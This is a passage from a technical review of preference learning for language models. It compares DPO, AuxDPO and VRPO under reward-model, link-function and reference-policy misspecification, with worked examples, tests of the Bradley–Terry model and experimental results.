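Shi and colleagues also use their cases to explain conflicting results from larger studies. Ivison and colleagues found that two-stage training can beat DPO when the reward model is good. DPO beat a two-stage method in Rafailov and colleagues' tests, but the reward model was a GPT-2 Large trained for only three epochs. Shi and colleagues proposed their explanation after these results were known, and r* is unknown for real preference data, so it can't be used to check whether a class is large enough.

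### Correcting DPO without a separate reward model

Gopalan and colleagues propose a way to keep the single training stage and remove the misspecification. Their starting point is the geometry of small policy changes, which are all that a large β allows. For a policy with one parameter θ, equal to zero at π_ref, let s(y) be the rate at which log π_θ(y) changes with θ. The penalised objective then changes by approximately

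θ · Cov(s, r*) − ½βθ² · Var(s),

with the covariance and variance taken under π_ref. The best value is θ = Cov(s, r*)/(β · Var(s)). The two-stage route therefore uses only the part of the reward that is correlated with s. Adding any function δ that is uncorrelated with s doesn't change the policy.

The three-response example has rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy and s = (1, −1, 0). The covariance of the rewards with s is −1/3 and the variance of s is 2/3, so θ = −1/(2β) and the implied reward is (−0.5, 0.5, 0). This implied reward favours the best response however often people compare each pair, whereas DPO's fit to the same example depends on those frequencies.

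The true reward is the sum of two parts:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

The second part is uncorrelated with s. The proposed method, AuxDPO, adds such a δ to the implied reward and fits δ and θ jointly. The sum can then reproduce every preference probability exactly, so the fit no longer depends on how often each pair occurs. After training, developers discard δ and keep the policy.

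Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently large β, AuxDPO comes within a small error of the two-stage solution. In the example at β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and the exact optimum is −0.053. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives −0.5 and the exact optimum is −1.0. AuxDPO at β = 1 raises the penalised value by 0.121 over the reference policy, compared with 0.154 for the exact optimum and 0.109 for DPO with equally common pairs.

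With real data, AuxDPO adds one number for each of the 2n responses, which together make up δ, and a penalty that pushes δ towards being uncorrelated with the policy's gradients. To be exactly uncorrelated, δ must satisfy one equation per policy parameter, and Gopalan and colleagues expect far more parameters than responses. If the gradients are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies all the equations, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. Any correction then comes from enforcing the equations loosely, so its size depends on the strength of the penalty.

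The table compares AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, IPO and DPOP. It gives the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The model trained either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on other MMLU-Pro questions.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
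| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO also did best in most tests of whether the model scores the preferred response above the rejected one, although IPO did better in one test with a smaller Llama model. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO also clearly outperformed DPO in further tests that trained only the last block or a small add-on to it, as a theory of too-small policy classes would predict. But none of the tests includes a two-stage method, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy that two-stage training would find.

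### A wrong preference model affects both routes

All the comparisons above assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Xu and colleagues point out that DPO makes this assumption just as the two-stage method does, because it applies the same logistic link to its implied rewards.

In Case 2, where 10% of the labels are flipped, an unrestricted policy trained with DPO has an implied reward gap of 1.416 instead of 2. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, both this policy and the two-stage policy produce the better response 80% of the time. With the correct gap, it would be 88%. In Case 3, with all pairs equally common, both methods leave the policy at π_ref. Using a larger policy class would not change the result in either case.

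Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a direct method that uses a different loss. It fits differences in implied reward to p* − ½ by least squares, up to a scale factor. If the policy class is unrestricted and π_ref generates both responses, the fitted score of each response is its average win rate against π_ref, apart from a constant. This target requires neither a true reward nor a logistic link, but it still gives each response a single score, so it can't represent the cycle in Case 3.

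### DPO's dependence on the reference policy

The DPO loss contains π_ref, but the loss for a separate reward model doesn't. DPO is therefore sensitive to a wrong reference policy, which Xu and colleagues count as a distinct kind of misspecification.

If the loss uses π̃ instead of π_ref, the implied reward of each response shifts by β log(π_ref/π̃). This shift can be large for long responses. For example, if the two models differ by 0.5 per token in log-probability over a 100-token response, the shift at β = 0.1 is 5 units of reward.

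If the policy class is unrestricted and the preference model is correct, DPO returns the policy proportional to π̃ · e^(r*/β), which is the best policy under a penalty for moving away from π̃. The two-stage route would return the same policy if its penalty also used π̃. Training on responses written by another model is therefore not harmful in itself, as long as the developer wants to stay close to the policy that appears in the loss.

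If the policy class is restricted, the policy may be unable to compensate for an incorrect π_ref. The implied reward can then be misspecified even if the class could have expressed r* with the correct π_ref. Learning a separate reward model avoids this error. An incorrect π_ref can still distort the policy training that follows, but the developer can correct the penalty and retrain the policy without refitting the reward.

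## Can the comparisons show which model is wrong?

A richer reward class can supply a missing feature, but it can't correct a wrong link function or turn cyclic preferences into a ranking. A developer with a bad policy therefore needs to know which model is wrong. Comparisons can often show that something is wrong, but identifying the model is harder, and the data that developers usually collect may not be enough to do it.

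### The trace each error leaves

When the reward model is wrong, its fit errors vary with some feature the model lacks. In Case 1, the errors disappear once the analyst adds squared length to the model.

If the link function is wrong, the errors in the predicted win rates vary systematically with the fitted reward gap between the two responses. An analyst can check for this by grouping the pairs by fitted gap and plotting how often the second response wins in each group against the logistic curve. If recording errors reverse 10% of the labels, the observed frequencies level off at 0.9 while the logistic curve continues towards 1.

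If no reward function can account for the preferences, any reward class, however large, will leave errors on closed loops of comparisons, such as a with b, b with c and c with a.

A wrong reward model and a wrong preference model can leave similar traces in the comparisons. Kallus points out that the plotted curve equals the true link only if the fitted reward gaps are right. If the gaps are wrong, the curve might not even increase.

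In the earlier example, people compare an answer that has no examples with one that has either one or three. They prefer the answer with examples 88.1% of the time in both cases. A reward proportional to the number of examples predicts 71.1% and 93.7%, so the plotted frequencies stay flat while the fitted reward gap triples. The reward model may be wrong because the first example is worth 2 units of reward and further examples are worth nothing. Alternatively, the link may be wrong because every example is worth so much that people always choose the answer with more of them, but recording errors reverse 12% of the labels. The two explanations fit these data equally well, but they predict different results for a pair that nobody compared. An answer with three examples should beat an answer with one 50% of the time under the first explanation and 88% under the second. About a dozen labels on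 that pair would usually be enough to tell which explanation is right.

### White's information matrix test

White's information matrix test checks whether the estimates of B, the noise in the gradient, and A, the curvature of the loss, differ by more than chance. This amounts to asking whether the average of

(Z − p_θ̂)(1 − 2p_θ̂)ΔΔᵀ

is far from zero. It therefore looks for one particular pattern, in which the model is systematically too confident or too cautious on pairs with large feature differences.

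In the example above, B is about 1.5 times A, and fewer than 100 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the difference. A rejection doesn't identify the cause, because the formula contains only the labels, the fitted probabilities and the features.

In Cases 1 and 3, A equals B because every fitted probability is one half, so the test has no power however large the fit errors are.

A test aimed at a specific alternative can do much better. In Case 1, checking whether the errors correlate with squared length detects the problem about 80% of the time with only 20 comparisons, but the analyst has to think of checking squared length first.

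### Tests of the Bradley–Terry model as a whole

Goodness-of-fit tests can be run without guessing which feature is missing. They give every item its own free score and check whether any set of scores reproduces the preference probabilities. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024), Makur and Singh developed such a test and proved how small a deviation it can detect. They extended the approach to any link function chosen in advance in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025).

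The 2025 version fits the scores on half of the labels and uses the other half to test them. Suppose a pair has k labels in the second half, W of them in favour of the first item, and the fitted probability is p̄. The pair contributes

W(W − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + p̄² − 2p̄W/k.

The first term is the share of label pairs in which both labels favour the first item, and it averages to p*². The whole expression therefore averages to (p* − p̄)², the squared fit error. The first term is undefined for an item pair with only one label, so the test leaves that item pair out. The main guarantee requires at least four labels per item pair, counted separately for each order of presentation.

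When people compare every pair of m items, with k labels per pair, the smallest typical deviation that any test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(mk). Each pair's estimate has noise of order 1/k, so the sum over roughly m² pairs has noise of order m/k. A typical deviation of ε adds m²ε² to the sum, which exceeds the noise once ε² is larger than about 1/(mk). Comparing every pair in both orders takes m(m − 1)k labels. Makur and Singh show that a random selection of pairs can also work, with a total of order km log m labels.

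The number of labels depends heavily on the kind of error. For three responses, the table gives the labels per pair needed to detect a violation of the log-odds condition 80% of the time, at the 5% level:

| Three responses | Mismatch in log-odds | Labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Case 3, the cycle | 4.16 | about 8 |
| Rewards 0, 3 and 6, with 10% of labels flipped | 1.49 | about 100 |
| Rewards 0, 1 and 2, with 10% of labels flipped | 0.14 | about 6,600 |

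Flips are easier to find when the gaps are large, because that is where the flipped link departs most from a logistic curve.

Makur and Singh applied their test to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where the items are language models, not individual responses. The theory doesn't specify the constants in the threshold, so they simulated data from random models that satisfy the assumption and used the 95th percentile of the test statistic as the threshold. They then split the votes at random many times, and the test statistic exceeded the threshold in about 10% of the splits with few language models and about 60% with 21.

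The result suggests that one score per language model is too simple for the larger groups, but it doesn't rule out a reward defined on individual responses. The votes pool many prompts, and pooling prompts can produce violations of Bradley–Terry even if every prompt satisfies it, just as pooling annotators can. The test also distinguished which answer came first, so if people favour the first answer, the data fail the test even when their choices otherwise depend on a reward. Frauen and colleagues allow for this by adding a position term to the reward difference. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry links gave similar results, so the votes are little help in choosing between them.

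### Comparing models on held-out data

Another approach is to fit a series of increasingly flexible models and compare their loss on held-out comparisons. If a larger reward model has a lower loss, the smaller one was probably too restrictive. If a model with a free probability for each pair has a lower loss than the best reward model, either the link function is wrong or no reward function can represent the preferences.

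The table gives the expected loss with unlimited training data. In each case, the three responses have feature values 0, 1 and 2. The version of Case 2 shown here has rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| Case | Reward proportional to the feature | Free score per response | Free probability per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wrong reward | 0.693 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 2: flipped labels | 0.5803 | 0.5803 | 0.5801 |
| 3: cycle | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

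The method clearly separates Case 1 from Case 3. The difference in Case 2 is so small that detecting it reliably would take about 80,000 test comparisons, even if both models had been fitted without error. Accuracy (the share of test pairs in which the model favours the response people chose) wouldn't reveal this difference, because all three models favour the same responses.

Zhang and colleagues compared a Bradley–Terry reward model with their vector-based preference model on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They trained both on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, starting from either a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model or an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the vector size that had the best average for each base model:

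| Test category | Gemma 2B, Bradley–Terry | Gemma 2B, vectors | Llama 8B, Bradley–Terry | Llama 8B, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 67.3 | 79.6 | 88.6 | 93.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 63.4 | 75.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Safety | 85.7 | 85.3 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| Reasoning | 83.0 | 88.6 | 96.5 | 95.4 |
| Average | 74.9 | 82.3 | 90.6 | 91.9 |

The average margin falls from 7.4 points to 1.3 with the larger base model, and at that size Bradley–Terry is ahead in two of the four categories. A single score can't represent a cycle however large the network is, so a 7.4-point margin caused by cycles should have persisted. Much of that margin probably reflects how well the small network learned from the data. The 1.3-point margin is also slightly overstated, because it comes from whichever of four vector sizes scored best on the benchmark itself.

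Accuracy on separate pairs is weak evidence of cycles in the preferences, because some reward function could get every pair right unless the same responses recur in several test pairs.

Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from AI feedback. The vector model reached 100% accuracy on all four. Bradley–Terry, which they describe as no better than guessing, reached 50.0% on one set and about 62% on the other three. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 62% is close to the maximum of 67%. The experiment shows that the vector model can learn cycles when they exist, but it doesn't measure how often human choices contain them.

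After three rounds, policies trained with the vector model won more comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo than policies trained with the Bradley–Terry model in all four of Zhang and colleagues' settings. They also wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they did worse than the Bradley–Terry policies in all four.

### Why language-model data hide the cause

The tests that can distinguish reward misspecification from preference-model misspecification need repeated labels for the same pair of responses or closed loops of comparisons. Typical preference data have few of either, because a prompt usually comes with two responses and one label.

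*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an exact condition for a set of comparisons to fit Bradley–Terry. For every pair of responses that people compared, the odds that the first beats the second must equal h(first)/h(second), where h assigns a positive number to each response. An isolated pair always meets the condition, since we can set h(second) to 1 and h(first) to the odds. So does a chain in which people compare a with b and b with c but never a with c. If h is otherwise unrestricted, each independent closed loop of comparisons adds one testable condition. Data with one pair per prompt contain no loops, so they have no testable conditions.

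Comparisons can fit the Bradley–Terry model for reasons unrelated to people's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the winners and losers for a prompt come independently from two distributions, the comparisons follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and an answer's reward is the logarithm of its probability among winners divided by its probability among losers. A developer who creates pairs by labelling a strong model's answer as better than a weak model's will therefore find no evidence against Bradley–Terry in the comparisons. The reward then describes how the two models' answers differ, regardless of which answers people would have chosen.

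In practice, a reward model can't set each response's score independently, because the same network scores every response. Different prompts therefore constrain one another, and fit errors can appear even in isolated pairs. A flexible network can remove these errors by distorting the reward.

In the earlier example, correctness is worth 3, a source 2 and politeness 1, and recording errors reverse 10% of the labels. Fitted weights of 1.83, 0.31 and 0.78 exactly reproduce the win rates for the original three kinds of pair. If people also compare a correct, polite answer with one that is neither correct nor polite, the fitted log-odds are 1.83 + 0.78 = 2.61. This predicts a win rate of 93%, but the recorded rate is 89%. Adding a feature for "both correct and polite", with a weight of −0.56, makes the fit exact again.

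The original three features could express the true reward, and the link was wrong, but by the usual rule the developer would conclude that the reward model was too simple. The new feature absorbed the link's error, and a large network can learn such combinations without anyone adding them. The mistake shows up only if people compare two correct answers that differ in politeness. The enlarged reward model predicts that the polite answer wins 55% of the time, but people choose it 68% of the time.

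### An error that more labels cannot reveal

In Case 2, with two responses, the better one wins 80.5% of the time. Several combinations of a true gap and a flip rate give exactly this figure:

| True reward gap | Share of labels flipped | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.416 | 0% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 80.5% |

A million labels would give the win rate to within about 0.1 percentage points but wouldn't be evidence for any row over the others. A goodness-of-fit test can't help, because the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Comparing the models' predictions on held-out labels can't help either, because no model can predict better than the true probability. The same is true for any number of prompts with one pair each if every response's score is a free parameter.

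Telling the rows apart requires different data or an assumption from outside the comparisons. For instance, a developer could insert control pairs in which one response is so much better that no attentive person would choose the other. If there were no recording errors, the worse response would almost never win. If it wins 10% of the time, the flip rate is about 10%, and 100 control labels give that estimate a standard error of 3 percentage points. This works only if the controls are one-sided and people make as many errors on them as on ordinary pairs.

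### Collecting data for diagnosis

Repeated labels on the same pair directly measure the fit error, which is the difference between the fitted and true probabilities, but they don't show its cause. With a fitted probability near one half and two labels per pair, about 45 pairs are enough to detect an error of 0.3, the size in Case 3. Detecting an error of 0.05 would take about 62,000 pairs, or 124,000 labels. Five labels per pair would reduce this to about 6,200 pairs, or 31,000 labels.

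A complete triple, in which someone labels all three pairs among three responses to a prompt, forms a closed loop that helps show which model is wrong. If the labels still violate the model when each response has its own free score, the cause can't be a missing feature. It must be the link, the absence of an underlying reward, or a disturbance such as position bias, which the developer can balance out by showing each pair in both orders. Kallus relies on such loops to separate the reward from an unknown link.

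If a reward exists and only the link is wrong, a single increasing curve should explain all the triples once the analyst estimates it. A cycle of majority preferences rules out every such curve. Milder violations can be ambiguous, and working out which model is wrong then takes triples with many different reward gaps.

Annotator identities show whether a cycle occurs in individuals' preferences or only in the pooled data. In the earlier example, three consistent annotators produce a pooled cycle in which each step has two-thirds support. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry assumption then requires looking at one person's preferences at a time. If every annotator labels all three pairs and has a consistent ranking, no individual's labels form a cycle. If instead each annotator independently chose the majority option on each pair with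 probability 2/3, a third of the individual triples would be cyclic on average, and the chance of seeing none among ten annotators would be under 2%. The repair depends on which kind of cycle it is, because separate rewards for different groups can describe a pooled cycle but not an individual one.

Knowing who gave each label can even reveal the flips in Case 2 if some people label the same pair twice. Suppose that each person has a settled preference, that 88.1% of people prefer the better response, and that recording errors reverse a random 10% of the labels. Two labels then disagree 18% of the time if they come from the same person, and 31% of the time if they come from different people. The 18% figure determines the flip rate, which can be used to recover the true gap of 2. If people's judgements also vary from one occasion to the next, labels from the same person disagree more often.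 If judgements vary as much within a person as between people, both rates are 31% and the flips cannot be detected.

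## Can the added variance be removed without correcting the model?

Part of the added variance can be removed without correcting the model. Fit errors add variance through the choice of pairs, so a developer who can generate more pairs can reduce it without collecting new labels. Ye and colleagues do this with variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which doesn't require knowing whether the reward model or the preference model is wrong.

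### How VRPO changes the loss

The first step is to fit an auxiliary preference model p_η, which predicts the preference probability more flexibly than the reward model. It can be a larger reward model if the simple one may lack features. If the preferences may not follow from any reward, it can be a model that does not assign a single score to each response, such as the vector-based model of Zhang and colleagues.

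The auxiliary model gives an expected loss for any pair of responses, labelled or not:

ℓ_η(θ) = −p_η log p_θ − (1 − p_η) log(1 − p_θ).

VRPO then chooses θ to minimise the average over the records of

ℓ(θ) − ℓ_η(θ) + average of ℓ_η(θ) over fresh pairs.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labelled pair. The second subtracts the auxiliary model's predicted loss for that pair. The third adds back the average predicted loss over new pairs that π_ref generates for the same prompt. A pair that is unusual for its prompt therefore has less influence on the estimate.

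Setting the gradient to zero gives

average of (Z − p_η)Δ + average of E[(p_η − p_θ)Δ | X] = 0.

The second average fits the reward model to the auxiliary model's predictions on fresh pairs, as if they were labels. The first uses the real labels to correct for errors in those predictions.

In the sample of 300 comparisons from Case 1, 110 compare lengths 0 and 1, 90 compare lengths 1 and 2, and 100 compare lengths 0 and 2. With every label replaced by its true probability, maximum likelihood gave a weight of 0.05 on length instead of the best-fitting value of 0. If the auxiliary model also gives the true probabilities, the first average is zero. The second average covers the three pairs equally often, whatever their counts in the sample, so the corrected estimate is exactly 0.

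### Why the target stays the same and the variance falls

The first average has expected value E[(p* − p_η)Δ], and the second has expected value E[(p_η − p_θ)Δ]. Their sum is E[(p* − p_θ)Δ], which does not contain p_η and is zero at θ̄. The target is therefore the same as for maximum likelihood, however poor the auxiliary model is. This requires the fresh pairs to have the same distribution as the labelled ones, so the developer must know π_ref.

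To find the variance, we can write each record's contribution at θ̄ as the sum of three uncorrelated parts:

- the label noise, (Z − p*)Δ;
- the auxiliary model's error, (p* − p_η)Δ, minus its average for the prompt;
- the average pull of the prompt, m(X).

Under maximum likelihood, the middle part is (p* − p̄)Δ minus its average for the prompt. VRPO therefore replaces the reward model's within-prompt fit error with the auxiliary model's. If the auxiliary model is exact, the middle part is zero and the variance falls by A⁻¹HA⁻¹/n, where H is the within-prompt part of the fit-error term.

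In Case 3, VRPO lowers the variance of a fitted gap from 8/n to 5.12/n. Maximum likelihood would require 56% more labels to reach the same precision. In Case 1, VRPO lowers the variance from 2/n to about 1.61/n, and maximum likelihood would require 24% more labels to match that. In Case 2, every pair contains the same two responses, so the two auxiliary terms cancel and VRPO returns the maximum-likelihood estimate.

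A rough auxiliary model already gives most of the benefit, because its error enters as a square. A model that has learned the wrong preferences does harm:

| Auxiliary probability for the usual winner in Case 3 | Variance of a fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (exact) | 5.12/n |
| 0.7 | 5.44/n |
| 0.5 | 8.00/n |
| 0.2 (cycle reversed) | 16.64/n |

These figures assume averaging over unlimited fresh pairs. With k fresh pairs per record, sampling them adds H/k to the variance of the gradient. In Case 3, an exact auxiliary model gives 5.12/n + 2.88/(kn), so one fresh pair per record brings no gain and five give 5.70/n.

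### Semi-supervised regression and prediction-powered inference

Statisticians had already used unlabelled data in this way. Chakrabortty and Cai (2017), in *Efficient and Adaptive Linear Regression in Semi-Supervised Settings*, considered a small sample with known outcomes and a much larger one with inputs only. One of their examples is medical records, where the clinical variables are available for every patient but someone must validate each diagnosis. Their method predicts the missing outcomes with a flexible regression, fits the linear model to those predictions, and combines the result with ordinary least squares to minimise variance.

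Extra unlabelled inputs help only when the linear model is wrong, because only then do the best-fitting coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs, which the unlabelled data show. According to *Semi-supervised linear regression* (2023), the gain from methods that use these inputs grows as the true relationship departs further from the linear model.

The method of Chakrabortty and Cai combines two estimates, so it can fall back on ordinary least squares when the flexible regression doesn't help. VRPO always gives the auxiliary terms full weight. If the reward model is right, VRPO can at best match maximum likelihood, and it does worse whenever the auxiliary model's error varies between pairs for the same prompt.

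Semi-supervised regression also draws completely new inputs, while VRPO draws only new responses to the same prompts. In the earlier example, where people prefer long answers to one kind of prompt and short answers to the other, VRPO lowers the variance from 8/n to 6.56/n. Of that 6.56/n, 5.12/n is label noise and 1.44/n is fit error that comes from which prompts are in the sample. Adding many unlabelled prompts from the same source, and generating responses to them, would bring the variance down to the label noise.

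*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a general procedure. It computes an estimate from a machine-learning model's predictions, then uses labelled data to measure and remove the bias that prediction errors cause. This correction is called the rectifier. For logistic regression, it is the average of the prediction error times the features, which for comparisons is the average of (Z − p_η)Δ, up to sign. VRPO with a linear reward is therefore prediction-powered logistic regression in which responses from π_ref are the unlabelled data.

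A later refinement gives the predictions an adjustable weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, when estimating an average, any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased and a suitable weight keeps the variance no higher than with the labels alone. The same approach works for VRPO if we multiply both auxiliary terms by the weight. With an exact auxiliary model and one fresh pair per record in Case 3, a weight of one half gives 6.56/n and full weight gives 8/n. A weight of zero restores maximum likelihood, which would be the safe choice if the reward model is already correct.

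### What the theorems guarantee

Ye and colleagues prove (Theorem 6.1) that when the reward model and the preference model are both correct, the corrected loss has its minimum at the true parameter if either π_ref or the auxiliary model is also correct. Statisticians call this double robustness.

When the main model is wrong, a bad auxiliary model still leaves the target at θ̄ as long as π_ref is right. But if π_ref is wrong and the auxiliary model is right, the estimate converges to the best fit for the wrong mix of pairs. In Case 1, suppose the labelled pairs are equally common but the developer generates fresh pairs from a policy that writes lengths 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The estimate then converges to 0.22 instead of 0. The protection against a wrong π_ref therefore holds only when the reward model is correct, and in that case VRPO can't reduce the variance.

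Theorem 6.2 covers right and wrong models alike and assumes that π_ref is known. Its regularity conditions are that θ̄ lies inside a bounded parameter set, that the loss has bounded first and second derivatives, that A is invertible, and that derivatives and expectations can change places. The theorem then gives

Var(θ̂) − Var(θ̃) = A⁻¹HA⁻¹/n + O(d^(3/2)/(n^(3/2)λ²)) + O(‖p_η − p*‖²/(nλ²)),

where θ̃ is the VRPO estimate, d is the number of weights, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of A, and ‖p_η − p*‖ is the auxiliary model's largest error. Both estimates have a bias around θ̄ of order d/(nλ), so the lower variance also means a lower mean squared error around θ̄.

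The last term in the formula is of order 1/n, like the gain, so it becomes negligible only if the auxiliary model's error shrinks towards zero as n grows. The gain is zero if the main model is right or π_ref is deterministic, since H is then zero.

Ye and colleagues also give a lower bound on the gain. They state that the smallest eigenvalue of the variance reduction is at least a multiple of the average squared difference between the pulls of two independent pairs for the same prompt. This claim is too strong when there are several weights. Suppose separate sets of pairs determine two weights, and only one set has fit errors. The variance of the other weight does not change, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. The bound does hold for the reduction summed over all weights.

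Their Theorem 6.3 extends the lower-variance result to the policy's suboptimality gap, but it assumes the restrictive condition that θ̄ also maximises expected reward.

### Fitting the auxiliary model on the same labels

In their experiments, Ye and colleagues train the auxiliary model on the same dataset as the reward model, so that their method doesn't benefit from extra information. The proof of Theorem 6.2 doesn't cover this case. It treats p_η as a fixed function, so the auxiliary terms cancel on average and the auxiliary model's errors are uncorrelated with the label noise. A model trained on the same labels depends on that noise, and none of the listed conditions accounts for this dependence.

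The gap is harmless in the small cases. If people compare each of the three pairs in Case 3 many times, the observed win rates can serve as the auxiliary model, and the large-sample variance is still 5.12/n.

Language-model data usually have one label per pair, and a large network used as the auxiliary model can memorise those labels. The first average in the gradient condition is then close to zero and doesn't correct the network's errors on new pairs. Suppose that in Case 1 such a network reproduces every training label but predicts that, for new answers, length 2 beats length 0 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The VRPO estimate is then 0.13 instead of 0, and more comparisons won't help if the network keeps making the same mistake. If the first average used labels that the network had not seen, it would correct the error and bring the estimate back to 0.

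Cross-fitting solves this problem. A developer splits the records into, say, five parts, and for each part uses an auxiliary model trained on the other four. Xu and colleagues recommend it for their estimator when no independently trained models are available. Chakrabortty and Cai use cross-validation in the prediction step for a similar reason, and Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the predictor is independent of the data. Training five large networks instead of one takes much more compute, but without cross-fitting, proving the guarantee also requires showing that the auxiliary model doesn't overfit.

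### Why keep the simpler reward model?

If the auxiliary model is accurate, a developer could use it instead of the reward model. In Case 1 this would work far better than VRPO. With 100 comparisons and β = 1, VRPO reduces the expected suboptimality gap by about 0.0009, while a reward model that includes squared length reduces it by about 0.9, ignoring sampling error. VRPO makes the estimate of θ̄ more precise, but θ̄ still gives length a weight of zero.

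Ye and colleagues defend the simple model because more complex preference models can take more computation and slow down policy learning. This argument is reasonable when the auxiliary model compares two responses, because policy training then needs a second response to compare with each one the policy generates. It is weaker when the auxiliary model is itself a larger reward model, which could score the policy's responses directly.

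A better reason to use VRPO is its robustness to errors in the auxiliary model. A policy trained directly on the auxiliary model is affected by all of that model's errors, whereas VRPO keeps the same target even when the model is poor. This is useful if the simple reward is only slightly wrong and the developer doesn't trust the auxiliary model enough to use it alone.

An accurate auxiliary model learns p*, the probability of the recorded choice, which includes the effect of any flipped labels, so it doesn't necessarily recover the true reward either. In Case 2, VRPO therefore leaves the bias of −0.584 and the variance of 6.36/n unchanged.

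### Experiments with VRPO

Ye and colleagues test the one-stage version of VRPO, which applies the corrected loss to the reward implied by the policy, on three datasets. They intend each to represent a different kind of error:

| Dataset | Model they believe is wrong | Language model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | Reward model | Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | Sentiment classifier |
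| Anthropic HH dialogues | Preference model | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | GPT-4o-mini |
| TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts | Reference policy | Pythia, 1 billion | GPT-4o-mini |

The IMDb experiment used 250,000 sampled prompts, each the first five words of a film review. The true reward was the classifier's probability that the completed review is positive. VRPO reached an expected reward of about 0.95 with the true preference probabilities and the correct reference policy. When one of the two was deliberately wrong, it reached between 0.8 and 0.95, and when both were wrong, it fell below 0.8. The wrong preference probabilities came from an extreme auxiliary model that reversed every probability.

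VRPO also beat direct preference optimization (DPO) when it used DPO's own fitted reward as the auxiliary model. Lower variance can't explain this result, because if DPO has reached its minimum, its parameters also satisfy VRPO's gradient condition. At that minimum, the average of (Z − p_η)Δ is zero for DPO's own fitted probabilities. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO fitted the preferences poorly, which suggests that the improvement comes from optimisation rather than sampling error. Training also differed, with three epochs (passes through the data) for DPO and one for VRPO.

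With β = 0.1 for both methods, DPO stayed much closer to the reference policy than VRPO did. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also ran DPO with β = 0.05 and 0.02, and VRPO still generally achieved higher reward at the same KL divergence.

An earlier version of the paper describes the model in this experiment as correct or approximately correct, in which case the theory predicts no asymptotic gain. The current version treats the reward model as wrong, but even then only a limited amount of variance can be removed. The labels follow Bradley–Terry with rewards between 0 and 1, so no preference probability exceeds σ(1) = 0.731. As long as the fitted probabilities lie between one half and the true ones, fit error makes up at most 21% of the expected squared error in the labels.

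On HH, VRPO won between 53% and 98% of comparisons with nine baselines. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, its length-controlled win rate was 92.95%, against 92.16% for Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels. The benchmark has 805 instructions, and a plain win rate of that size has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so this difference is too small to show which method is better.

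The earlier version of the paper gives HH results at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's answers are. VRPO won 78% to 81% of comparisons with DPO and 92% to 95% with the supervised model. VRPO used a hinge loss in these experiments because cross-entropy made the gradients explode. DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO, so the change of loss alone doesn't explain VRPO's lead. But the hinge loss has a kink, so it violates the smoothness condition of Theorem 6.2, and its best-fitting parameter generally differs from that of the cross-entropy loss.

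The corrected cross-entropy loss may itself cause instability. On a labelled pair, its first two terms combine to −(Z − p_η) times the fitted reward difference. This product has no lower limit, and only the loss on the fresh pairs offsets it. A flexible network that can change the scores of labelled responses without affecting those of fresh ones could therefore keep lowering the loss.

The judge's preferences also make the win rates harder to interpret. For HH, GPT-4o-mini chose the more helpful answer, although some of the dataset's labels concern harmlessness. In some sample judgments, it rewarded false detail. In one dialogue, VRPO correctly confirms that Facebook's new name is Meta but falsely adds that "meta" is the Greek word for metamorphosis. The judge preferred this answer to DPO's shorter one because of the extra background.

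On TL;DR, the improvements were modest. The reference policy came from supervised training on human-written summaries. Ye and colleagues consider it a poor description of how the compared summaries were produced, and suggest that this is why the gain was smaller. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the human labels how much fit error there was to remove.

The two-stage tests are closer to the theory. Here the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to HH with either the usual loss or the corrected one, then trained policies on both. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The table gives the win rate of the policy trained on the corrected reward:

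| Sampling temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 48% | 60% | 62% | 58% | 64% |
| GRPO | Not tested | 52% | 59% | 77% | Not reported |

The gains are smaller than those over DPO on the same dataset, possibly because part of VRPO's lead over DPO came from differences in training.

None of these experiments measures the variance or mean squared error of the estimated reward parameters, the quantities Theorem 6.2 describes. A direct test would refit both estimators on many resampled datasets and compare how much their estimates vary. The theory also requires far more comparisons than parameters, but the IMDb experiment has about 2,000 parameters for every prompt, so the large-sample formulas can't predict the size of any gain there.

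### Estimating a policy's win rate instead

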